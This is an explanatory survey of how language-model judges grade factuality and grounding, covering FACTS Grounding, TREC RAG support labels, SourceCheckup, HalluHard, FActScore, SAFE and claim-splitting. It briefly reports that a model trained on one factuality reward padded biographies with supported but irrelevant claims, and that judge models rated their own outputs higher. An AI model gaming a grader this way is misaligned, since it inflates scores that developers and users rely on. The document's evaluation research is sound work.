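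The choice of template also depended on the metric. Jacovi and colleagues chose templates by macro-F1, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the implicit span-level template scored slightly higher than the span-level template, 70.2 to 68.9. On balanced accuracy, the span-level template scored higher, 78% to 72%. With that template, the judge would have accepted 21% of ungrounded answers instead of 45%, but it would also have rejected twice as many grounded ones.

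The reported rates are consistent with 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded answers, a total of 406, though Jacovi and colleagues state 402. With only 62 ungrounded answers, a false pass rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 56% could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-4o's range from 18% to 98% is too wide for that. The chosen templates' rates are probably slightly better than they would be on new answers, because the researchers picked the best of seven results on the same answers.

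### What averaging the judges fixes

Three of the models on the first leaderboard were also its judges. Language models tend to favor their own answers, and Jacovi and colleagues found that these judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this bias, because each judge contributes only a third of the final score. It also spreads the benefit among the companies, since all nine models on that leaderboard came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and each company had one judge on the panel.

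The effect is hard to see in any single result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to favor itself on the public prompts, ranking itself first before any disqualifications while the other two judges ranked it fourth. But it also ranked itself fourth on the private prompts. Google's lead does not seem to depend on having a Google judge, since GPT-4o also gave Gemini models the top three places on the public prompts.

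The judges differed far more in how strict they were. Averaged over the nine models, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 84% of the answers to the public prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78% and GPT-4o 68%. But a strict judge lowers every model's score, so it need not change the ranking much. When Jacovi and colleagues combined the judges' rankings by comparing models in pairs, they got the same order as from the average scores.

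FACTS averages the verdicts of its three judges, so the panel's error rates are the judges' average rates, 45% for false passes and 11% for false fails. An ungrounded answer that only one judge passes earns a third of a point. A majority vote would give it nothing, and would remove any other mistake that only one judge makes.

Neither method removes mistakes that all the judges share, and these are fairly common. Cheng and colleagues later tested the same three models, using the version 1 prompt, on 320 labelled answers. Their published precision and recall imply that 68 of the answers were ungrounded, and that GPT-4o rejected 20 of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 10. Even if no two judges rejected the same ungrounded answer, they caught only 49 in total. At least 19 ungrounded answers therefore passed all three judges, and no way of combining the verdicts would have caught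 them.

### Version 2: new judges, lower scores

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) introduced version 2 of FACTS Grounding, which kept the same prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and gave the judges a slightly modified prompt template. The suite also added three tests, which cover questions about pictures, short questions answered from memory, and questions that require web search. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, holds the private prompts and runs the tests.

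Cheng and colleagues chose this pair using the same 320 labelled answers. The rates below follow from their precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Judge's prompt | False pass | False fail | Share of all answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 71% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 85% | 1% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 72% | 21% | 77% |
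| GPT-5 | Version 1 | 72% | 7% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 32% | 27% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 51% | 17% | 77% |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 accepted about as many ungrounded answers as GPT-4o did. The new prompt cut GPT-5's false pass rate from 72% to 32% but nearly quadrupled its false fail rate. For this judge, most of the change in strictness came from the prompt's wording, not from using a newer model. The two new judges are better overall than the old ones, with an average balanced accuracy of 68% compared with 56%, but they are still weak graders. Accepting every answer would give a plain accuracy of 79% on this set, higher than GPT-5's 72% or Gemini 2.5 Flash's 76%.

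The old judges also did much worse here than in their original test, where their false pass rates ranged from 32% to 56%. The errors in these answers may be subtler, and the prompt may not have suited each judge as well as the template originally chosen for it. Whatever the cause, the false pass rate on one set of answers poorly predicted the rate on the next, which is a problem for a leaderboard that has to grade new models for years.

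On average, the three old judges passed 86% of the 320 answers and the two new judges passed 70%, about 16 points fewer. Compared with the human labels, the old panel's pass rate was 7 points too high and the new panel's was 8 points too low.

Leaderboard scores fell by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from version 1. In version 2 the two models scored 74.2% and 69.9%, with Pro still ahead. The two versions may not have tested identical releases of the models, but a change of judges is enough to explain drops of 14 and 15 points, so the drops don't show that the models got worse.

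Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 ranking. Behind it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were practically tied, given margins of error of about two points. Those margins reflect the limited number of prompts but not the judges' mistakes. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%.

The two judges took second and third place. Under version 2, a Google or OpenAI model gets half its score from a judge made by the same company, while models from Anthropic and xAI never do. If the new judges favored their own companies' models by the 3.23% found in version 1, the advantage would be about 1.5 points. That is far too little to explain the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, but it could change the order of models with close scores. Keeping a third judge from Anthropic would have reduced the problem, at least for Anthropic's models.

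By 25 March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had taken the lead in FACTS Grounding with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That may be near the highest achievable score, since even a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78% if the judges rejected grounded answers as often as they did in validation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the full suite with an average of 67.71%. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 68.8% in December, so the December and March lists may not cover the same models or prompts.

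### Fact lists for questions about pictures

FACTS Multimodal, the suite's test with pictures, has about 1,500 questions. In place of a reference document, human annotators write a list of facts for each question and mark some as essential. A judge then checks that the answer covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, common knowledge or the picture. An answer has to pass both checks.

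One question shows a photograph of an orange locomotive with the number 2203 on its front and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The two essential facts on the list are that this is locomotive 2203 of the Sonora-Baja California railroad and that it was introduced in 1949. The model under test identified the locomotive correctly. It added that the model line dates from 1939, that this locomotive was built in 1945, and that the Mexican railroad bought it in 1964. The judge failed the answer for covering only one of the two essential facts and for contradicting the 1949 date.

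"Introduced" could refer to the design, to this locomotive or to its service with the railroad, and the model gave a separate date for each. The annotator may still have been right about 1949 and the model wrong, but the judge's explanation doesn't address the ambiguity. It treats 1939 and 1945 as errors because they differ from the date in the list, so the judge would have given the same verdict if the list were wrong.

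An answer can also fail by contradicting a minor fact in the list. Another question asks for a description of a mural of the letters A to I. One model's description covered all four essential facts but placed the artist's signature in white text in the corner of the mural. It failed because a non-essential fact in the list says the name appears in black text below the mural. Long, detailed answers are more likely to contain such contradictions, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% to 60%) but avoided contradictions less often (59% to 65%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score in December, at 46.9%, and still led in March.

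Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's two decisions with human judgments. On contradictions, the judge passed 22% of the answers in which people had found a contradiction and failed 18% of those in which they had not. On coverage, it passed 17% of the answers that people considered incomplete and failed 36% of those they considered complete.

The coverage test could not have exposed a wrong fact list, because the annotators, like the judge, marked which essential facts from the list appeared in the answer. For contradictions, annotators looked at the picture and went through the answer sentence by sentence, so a wrong entry might have led them to disagree with the judge, but this would have counted as the judge's mistake. Cheng and colleagues had three people check every stored answer in their test of short factual questions, but they describe no such check for the fact lists.

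## Citations checked by people and by a model: the TREC 2024 evaluation

The judges in FACTS Grounding have to search a whole document for evidence. When an answer cites a source for each sentence, a person or a model can go straight to that source. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that is more than 30 years old, has compared human and model checks of such citations. Its human assessors come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

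In 2024 one TREC track covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The organizers chose questions from recent Bing searches that need a long answer, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". The answers had to draw on a collection of 113.5 million short web passages. Some systems searched the collection themselves, and others used a list of passages from the organizers. Each sentence in an answer could cite up to 20 passages.

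*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the NIST assessors with GPT-4o on 36 questions and 45 submissions. The assessors and the model each read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The passage supports everything in the sentence | 1 |
| Partial support | The passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it | 0.5 |
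| No support | The passage supports none of the sentence, or the sentence has no citation | 0 |

GPT-4o's prompt included a suggested test: would it be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence? This test is close to Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution. The model gave a label without an explanation.

Weighted precision and weighted recall summarize the labels. Suppose a reply has three sentences, the first with partial support (weight 0.5), the second with full support (weight 1) and the third with no citation. Weighted precision is the average weight of the cited sentences, (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Weighted recall divides the same total by all three sentences, which gives 0.5, so it penalizes a system that leaves sentences uncited.

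Checking only the first citation saved enough money to cover more questions, but it makes the scores too low for some answers. A sentence that combines facts from two passages can be graded as partially supported at best, and a sentence supported only by its second citation is graded as unsupported.

### Judging from scratch and editing the model's labels

For 22 of the questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of them. For the other 14 questions, with 4,165 pairs, they could see and edit GPT-4o's labels, and agreement was 72%. Kappa, calculated from the published label counts, is about 0.33 for the pairs labelled from scratch and 0.57 for the others.

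Agreement rose unevenly. The next table, calculated from the same counts, shows the share of pairs on which the assessor chose the same label as GPT-4o.

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Most of the gain in agreement came from partial support, the label with the vaguest boundaries. Outright contradictions, in which GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none, were no rarer with editing. They made up 5.9% of pairs when assessors labeled from scratch and 6.3% when they edited GPT-4o's labels.

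Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a starting value they have been shown, would produce roughly this pattern. An assessor who can't decide between "partial" and "none" has little reason to change a label already on the screen, but will still overrule one that looks plainly wrong. Agreement then rises even if the assessors' reading hasn't improved.

Assessors may also have read more carefully when they could see the model's label. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence describing Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19, although the passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Seeing a "full support" label might have prompted that assessor to reread the passage. The two conditions also used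 different questions, and the 14 may have been easier. Thakur and colleagues did not test for anchoring, which would mean showing assessors some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many they kept. Until somebody does that, 56% is the safer estimate of how closely GPT-4o matches people on this task.

### A second human opinion

GPT-4o was the more lenient grader. In the from-scratch condition, it found no support in 18% of pairs, while the assessors found none in 35%. To find out which labels were right, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch.

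| Condition | Second person agreed with GPT-4o | Second person agreed with the NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| With editing | 52% | 37% |

The second row is also relevant to anchoring. In those pairs, the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it. If seeing the label had mainly made assessors more careful, the second person should usually have agreed with their rejections, but the second person agreed with GPT-4o more often.

 

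This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is the better grader, because the evidence is one person's opinion and that person was also lenient. They chose full support for 50% of the disputed pairs, while the NIST assessors had chosen no support for 47% and GPT-4o had chosen partial support for about half. Some of the preference for GPT-4o may therefore come from shared leniency. The sample also excludes every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so it can't show how often both were wrong.

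Both GPT-4o and the human assessors made mistakes. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and rated sentences as partially supported when they only shared a passage's theme. Assessors sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. One rated a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup as fully supported, while GPT-4o correctly judged that the passage didn't support it.

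Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On the from-scratch pairs, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Because the two models agreed this much with each other, neither is a good check on the other's mistakes.

The disagreements had less effect on how the submissions ranked. People and GPT-4o put roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order, for both scores and in both conditions. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was above 0.79 in every case.

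### The 2025 track

TREC repeated the exercise in 2025 with longer requests of two or three sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares judgments by NIST assessors with those of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 17 of these requests. The two sets of judgments ranked the submissions similarly, and the paper calls the model a reliable surrogate for people when comparing whole submissions.

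The model graded more leniently than the assessors, by an amount that varied widely between submissions. The best submission had a weighted recall of 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from the model. Another had 0.78 from the assessors and 0.82 from the model. A third had 0.48 from the assessors and 0.79 from the model, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's scores would therefore not correct them.

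The 2025 results also show that an answer's support score reveals little about its usefulness. Assessors separately checked 20 submissions for essential facts that a good answer should contain. The submission with the best support score contained the fewest of those facts, 6%. The submission with the most, 39%, had a weighted recall for support of only 0.36.

### SourceCheckup and the doctors

Checking medical citations takes expensive experts. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that automates the work. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the steps. GPT-4 writes a question based on a page from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference site UpToDate or a medical forum on Reddit. The model under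 test answers the question and lists web sources. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements, and the software downloads the sources. GPT-4 then compares every statement with every source, so an answer with six statements and four sources takes 24 checks.

A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and a response passes only if all its statements do. The 2025 study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the responses failed.

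In the 2024 version, three doctors provided the validation. GPT-4's verdict matched the majority of the doctors on 88% of 284 pairs, which was higher than the average agreement between two doctors. That is encouraging, but the paper says in one place that the doctors decided whether the source supported the statement, and in another that they scored whether GPT-4's decision was correct. If they could see that decision, anchoring may have raised the agreement, as it may have in TREC's editing condition.

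The 88% agreement on pairs also gives only a loose idea of how accurate the 30% figure for statements is, because a statement passes if GPT-4 accepts any one of its sources. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly accepted 10% of the pairs in which the source doesn't support the statement. If its mistakes were independent, a statement with five irrelevant sources would have a 41% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁵). A statement that several sources support is less likely to fail wrongly, since GPT-4 would have to reject all of them.

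### HalluHard: reading the full source

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) grade these two failures separately in *HalluHard*. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, identifies a third, in which the source isn't good enough for the reader's purpose, given its age, study design and the people it covers.

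HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, with another model writing the two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Outside programming, every factual claim is supposed to have a citation. The grader extracts the cited claims and searches the web for up to five rounds. It opens web pages and PDFs in full, selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, and has GPT-5-mini decide whether the reference is real and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For programming, the grader checks the whole response for invented packages and functions.

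The best result was 30.2%, from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search; without search, its rate was 60.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its "thinking" mode, had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
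| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models seldom invented papers, but they often cited real papers for claims those papers didn't contain. A grader that only checked whether links worked would have missed most of these failures. Error rates also rose in later turns, except in programming. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the models they examined, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came up again.

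To validate HalluHard's grader, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses about research. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the grader agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. An OpenAI model with web search agreed with it on 84.9%, a difference of about four claims, so the sample is too small to show that HalluHard's grader is better. On legal cases, one person reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on content. That person was asked whether the grader was right, so its verdicts may again have anchored the reviewer's judgment.

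Most disagreements about content concerned strictness. In one case an answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping students who struggle, and added sample questions for a physics class. HalluHard's grader failed the claim because the questions aren't in the book. The OpenAI model passed it, treating the questions as illustrations of Dweck's advice, and the human verdict was also a pass. The two postgraduates differed in the same way, with one wanting the source's own terms and the other accepting a paraphrase. Some of HalluHard's 30% therefore depends on how strict the grader is, though strictness alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 60% to 30% under the same grader.

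The rules for counting citations matter as much as the grader's accuracy. Suppose a reply about the Harlow Street Bridge lists the newspaper report as a source but puts no citation after the sentence "Edith Marsh designed it." TREC's assessors would record no support. SourceCheckup would compare the sentence with the newspaper report and pass it. HalluHard would leave it out of the count, because it grades only claims with a citation. Error rates from the three evaluations therefore can't be compared, even for the same model.

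### Support and correctness in a university chatbot

All of these graders check support, but a small study from MacEwan University in Canada also had people and a model grade correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMN Bot, a prototype chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. It runs on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which makes it cheap to host, and it draws on a few pages of policy text. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness and for groundedness, meaning support from the policy text, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

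| | Human average | GPT-5.4 average | Difference | Kappa | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 28 of 39 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.202 | 0.14 | 18 of 43 |

(The software blocked four hostile questions before retrieving any text, so they have no groundedness score. The kappas give partial credit for near misses.)

GPT-5.4 and the human consensus gave different scores to 11 of the 39 answers, but their averages differed by only 0.035 because the higher and lower scores mostly cancelled out. The differences did not cancel out on correctness, where GPT-5.4 gave higher scores overall.

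Correctness is likely to be harder to grade than support. To grade support, a judge compares two given texts. To grade correctness, it also needs the right answer and has to decide how much of it a reply must include. What a model learned in training is little help with one university app's rules for postponing exams. Farinas and colleagues wrote a gold answer for each question, but they mention giving the judge only the retrieved policy text. If GPT-5.4 didn't have the gold answers, it was grading without a reference answer, which made judges much less reliable in the study by Chandak and colleagues. People found correctness harder to grade too. The three raters gave identical scores for groundedness on 90% of the answers and for correctness on 56%.

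The pattern did not recur in a second test. When the same people scored answers from an uncompressed version of the model, GPT-5.4's kappa with them was 0.39 for groundedness and 0.46 for correctness. The raters also agreed with each other about equally on the two scales. With around 40 answers in each test, kappa can vary widely by chance, so the 0.14 is weak evidence about judges in general.

The human raters' average score for correctness rose from 1.240 to 1.434 with the uncompressed model, while GPT-5.4's scores rose much less. A university that relied on GPT-5.4's scores alone could have concluded that the cheaper, compressed model was almost as accurate.

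## FActScore and SAFE: claims checked against Wikipedia and web search

HalluHard's grader starts from the sources that an answer cites. Many chatbot answers cite nothing, so a grader has to find evidence for every claim itself. FActScore (2023) looks for evidence in Wikipedia, and SAFE (2024) searches the web with Google. Both split a long answer into short claims, check each claim separately and base the score on how many pass. Researchers still use their prompts and build on their designs, and OpenAI took prompts from both for its own tests of ChatGPT models.

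### How FActScore works

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models to write short biographies. To grade them, a language model splits each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A search tool picks relevant passages from Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether they support each fact. Grading whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

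If A is the list of atomic facts in an answer y, and C is the source of knowledge, the answer's score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it did not decline to answer. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that C doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions.

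Suppose a chatbot writes: "Edith Marsh was an engineer, born in 1896. She designed the Harlow Street Bridge, which opened in 1931, and she later taught in Leeds." Wikipedia's article on Marsh gives the same wrong date for the bridge as the leaflet and doesn't mention her teaching.

| Atomic fact | Wikipedia article | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith Marsh was an engineer | States it | Supported | Yes |
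| Edith Marsh was born in 1896 | States it | Supported | Yes |
| Edith Marsh designed the Harlow Street Bridge | States it | Supported | Yes |
| The Harlow Street Bridge opened in 1931 | States it, wrongly | Supported | No |
| Edith Marsh taught in Leeds | Doesn't mention it | Not supported | Yes |

The biography scores 4/5, or 80%. Four of the five facts are also true, but not the same four.

Min and colleagues first had people check the claims, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had access to a search engine, 71.5%. Scores were much lower for biographies of obscure people, with ChatGPT's falling from 80% for the most famous to 16% for the least.

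### How close the automatic scores came

The automatic version takes five passages from the person's Wikipedia article and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. Min and colleagues tried several judges. One variant requires the fact to pass a second test as well, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well that word can be predicted from Wikipedia's text. The table compares the automatic scores with the human ones.

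| Grader | InstructGPT's score | ChatGPT's score | PerplexityAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Small Llama model with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Small Llama model with passages and second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

When ChatGPT graded without passages, it accepted most of the claims that InstructGPT and ChatGPT had made up. With passages, the scores were much closer to the human figures. Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but no single grader in the table achieves that for all three models. The Llama model with both tests is within 1.4 points of the human figure for two of them, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Without human labels, a developer testing a new model wouldn't know which grader to trust. Min and colleagues recommend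 running the two best graders, which at least put the three models in the right order.

A judge can also get the overall score nearly right while misjudging many individual facts. On ChatGPT's biographies, the Llama model's score was 0.4 points off, compared with 6.8 points for the ChatGPT judge. But the ChatGPT judge was better at finding individual unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80 against 71. Most of its mistakes were unsupported facts that it accepted, which pushed its score up. The Llama model wrongly accepted about as many facts as it wrongly rejected, so its mistakes had little effect on the overall score.

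FActScore also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England contained accurate statements but omitted how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded.

### SAFE and the F1@K score

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. They introduced it with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote to elicit long answers, according to DailyAI. The grader itself ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It works in four steps:

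1. The model splits the answer into individual facts, using a prompt adapted from FActScore's.
2. It rewrites each fact to stand alone. "She later taught in Leeds" becomes "Edith Marsh later taught in Leeds."
3. It removes facts that aren't relevant to the question. In the developers' example, a user asks about the Eiffel Tower and the answer mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.
4. For each remaining fact, it sends queries to Google, reasons about the results in several steps and decides whether they support the fact.

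The developers also proposed a score that rewards longer answers. If an answer has n claims and S of them are supported, its precision is P = S/n. Its recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. The final score combines the two:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

With K set to 8, the biography of Marsh has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 4/8 = 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.62. A longer biography with seven supported claims out of ten has a lower precision, 0.7, but a higher recall, 0.88, and a higher F1@K, 0.78.

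This "recall" measures only quantity, because any supported claim counts toward K, however trivial. It can also penalize a good short answer. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) used the same formula on questions that mostly need a brief reply, with K set to 4. GPT-4o kept to the point, averaging 3.4 claims per answer, of which 74.7% were supported. Claude 3 Haiku added background, averaging 5.5 claims, of which 72.7% were supported, and got the higher score.

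The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, K depends on which other models are in the test, so adding several models that make many claims could lower the score of a model whose answers haven't changed.

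### Splitting an answer into claims

A grader can go wrong when it splits a text into claims, before it checks any evidence. Suppose it turns the sentence about the bridge into both "Edith Marsh designed a bridge" and "Edith Marsh designed the Harlow Street Bridge". The biography now has five supported facts out of six, or 83%. If the grader instead keeps "designed the Harlow Street Bridge and later taught in Leeds" as one claim, that claim fails and the same biography scores three out of four, or 75%.

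*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, changing only the splitting method. Four of the methods appear below.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 35.3% |
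| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 33.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 33.0% |
| Grammatical analysis | 33.2 | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 24.1% |

With the last method, GPT-4 loses 20 points and falls from first place to third. That method builds claims from a sentence's grammar, and some of them, such as "Rights are civil," are too trivial to appear in an encyclopedia. Scores differ less among the methods that simply prompt a language model, but GPT-4's score still varies by about five points. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

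Overlap between claims is a common fault. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a blind human evaluation of several splitters. FActScore's splitter left out little, but almost all of its claims had some repetition. Song and colleagues found the same problem in SAFE, which turned one sentence about Longwood House into four claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world." Each repetition gives the repeated information more weight in the score.

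A splitter can also change a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a chatbot states the wrong date of birth for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the splitter replaces it with the correct one, 18 December 1949. The claim would pass even though the chatbot's date was wrong.

Outright mistakes in splitting answers into claims now seem to be rare. When two researchers checked 410 extracted claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one claim misstated the original answer, three were missing, and 13 didn't make sense without the surrounding text. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 text segments had been split badly, mostly in minor ways. Even with better models, evaluators still have to choose how finely to split an answer, and that choice can change a score by several points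 when every claim is accurate.

### Lost pronouns, opinions and irrelevant claims

FActScore's splitter extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Flaherty. FActScore can often still check such a claim because it searches only the article about that person, but in a Google query, "his" could refer to anyone. Vague statements are also common in the data that researchers use to test checkers. *Verifying the Verifiers* first had a language model look at each statement without its document, and removed about 42% of the examples because their statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," were too vague or impossible to verify.

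SAFE has a rewriting step to fix such claims and a relevance filter to remove padding, but the filter also removes relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's splitter and filter on five texts. The filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, which the writer had mentioned as particularly beautiful in answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles.

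Their own grader, VeriScore, fills in names and extracts only checkable claims in a single step, reading up to three sentences before each sentence and one after it for context. It skips opinions, advice, fiction and figurative comparisons. FActScore and SAFE extract these too, then lower the model's score when no source supports them. In a blind comparison, three people preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 93% of cases. This result somewhat overstates VeriScore's advantage because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter to save money and asked the raters to favor lists with little unverifiable content, the kind VeriScore was built to produce.

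VeriScore has no relevance filter. Song and colleagues never saw a model pad its answers with unrelated facts, so the omission seemed harmless in 2024. It is more of a problem when developers train models to score well on such graders. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with five published methods for improving accuracy. One method rewards any claim supported by evidence, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained supported claims unrelated to the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

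### Missed evidence and wrong verdicts

Even a well-formed claim can be graded wrongly if the grader searches in the wrong place. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this in its article on *Românul*, but not in the one on Arbore. The human annotator marked the claim as unsupported. FActScore's automatic version couldn't have found the evidence either, because it takes passages only from the person's own article.

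Web search covers far more pages than Wikipedia but often returns only short excerpts. VeriScore searches for each claim and checks it against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. When people judged 320 claims on this evidence, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted, and the other 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score mostly reflects missing evidence rather than contradicted claims.

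Reading whole pages may help less than expected. Song and colleagues opened the full pages for 15 of the unsettled claims and could confirm only one more, that Google's Angular software has a particular feature. Others were too vague, or combined facts that no single page connects. One page may report that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968, and another that he had a reputation as a great martial artist, but confirming that the victory "solidified" his reputation requires a source that links the two. Some later graders still collect longer passages. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one, FaStFact, that retrieves large chunks of documents because snippets often contain too little information.

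The judge can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right passage. The small Llama model accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the same problem in larger models.

Song and colleagues also trained a small Llama model as a cheap judge for VeriScore. Its F1 score was 0.84 on the 320 human-labelled claims. The model and the human labellers read the same snippets, so this score reflects wrong verdicts but not evidence missing from the snippets.

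### When the reference is silent, wrong or inconsistent

Wikipedia doesn't include every true fact about a person, especially if the person is little known. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims ChatGPT had made about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support. Three turned out to be true, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The choice of reference also affects comparisons between models. Amatya and colleagues found that switching the source of evidence changed scores more than any of the five training methods did.

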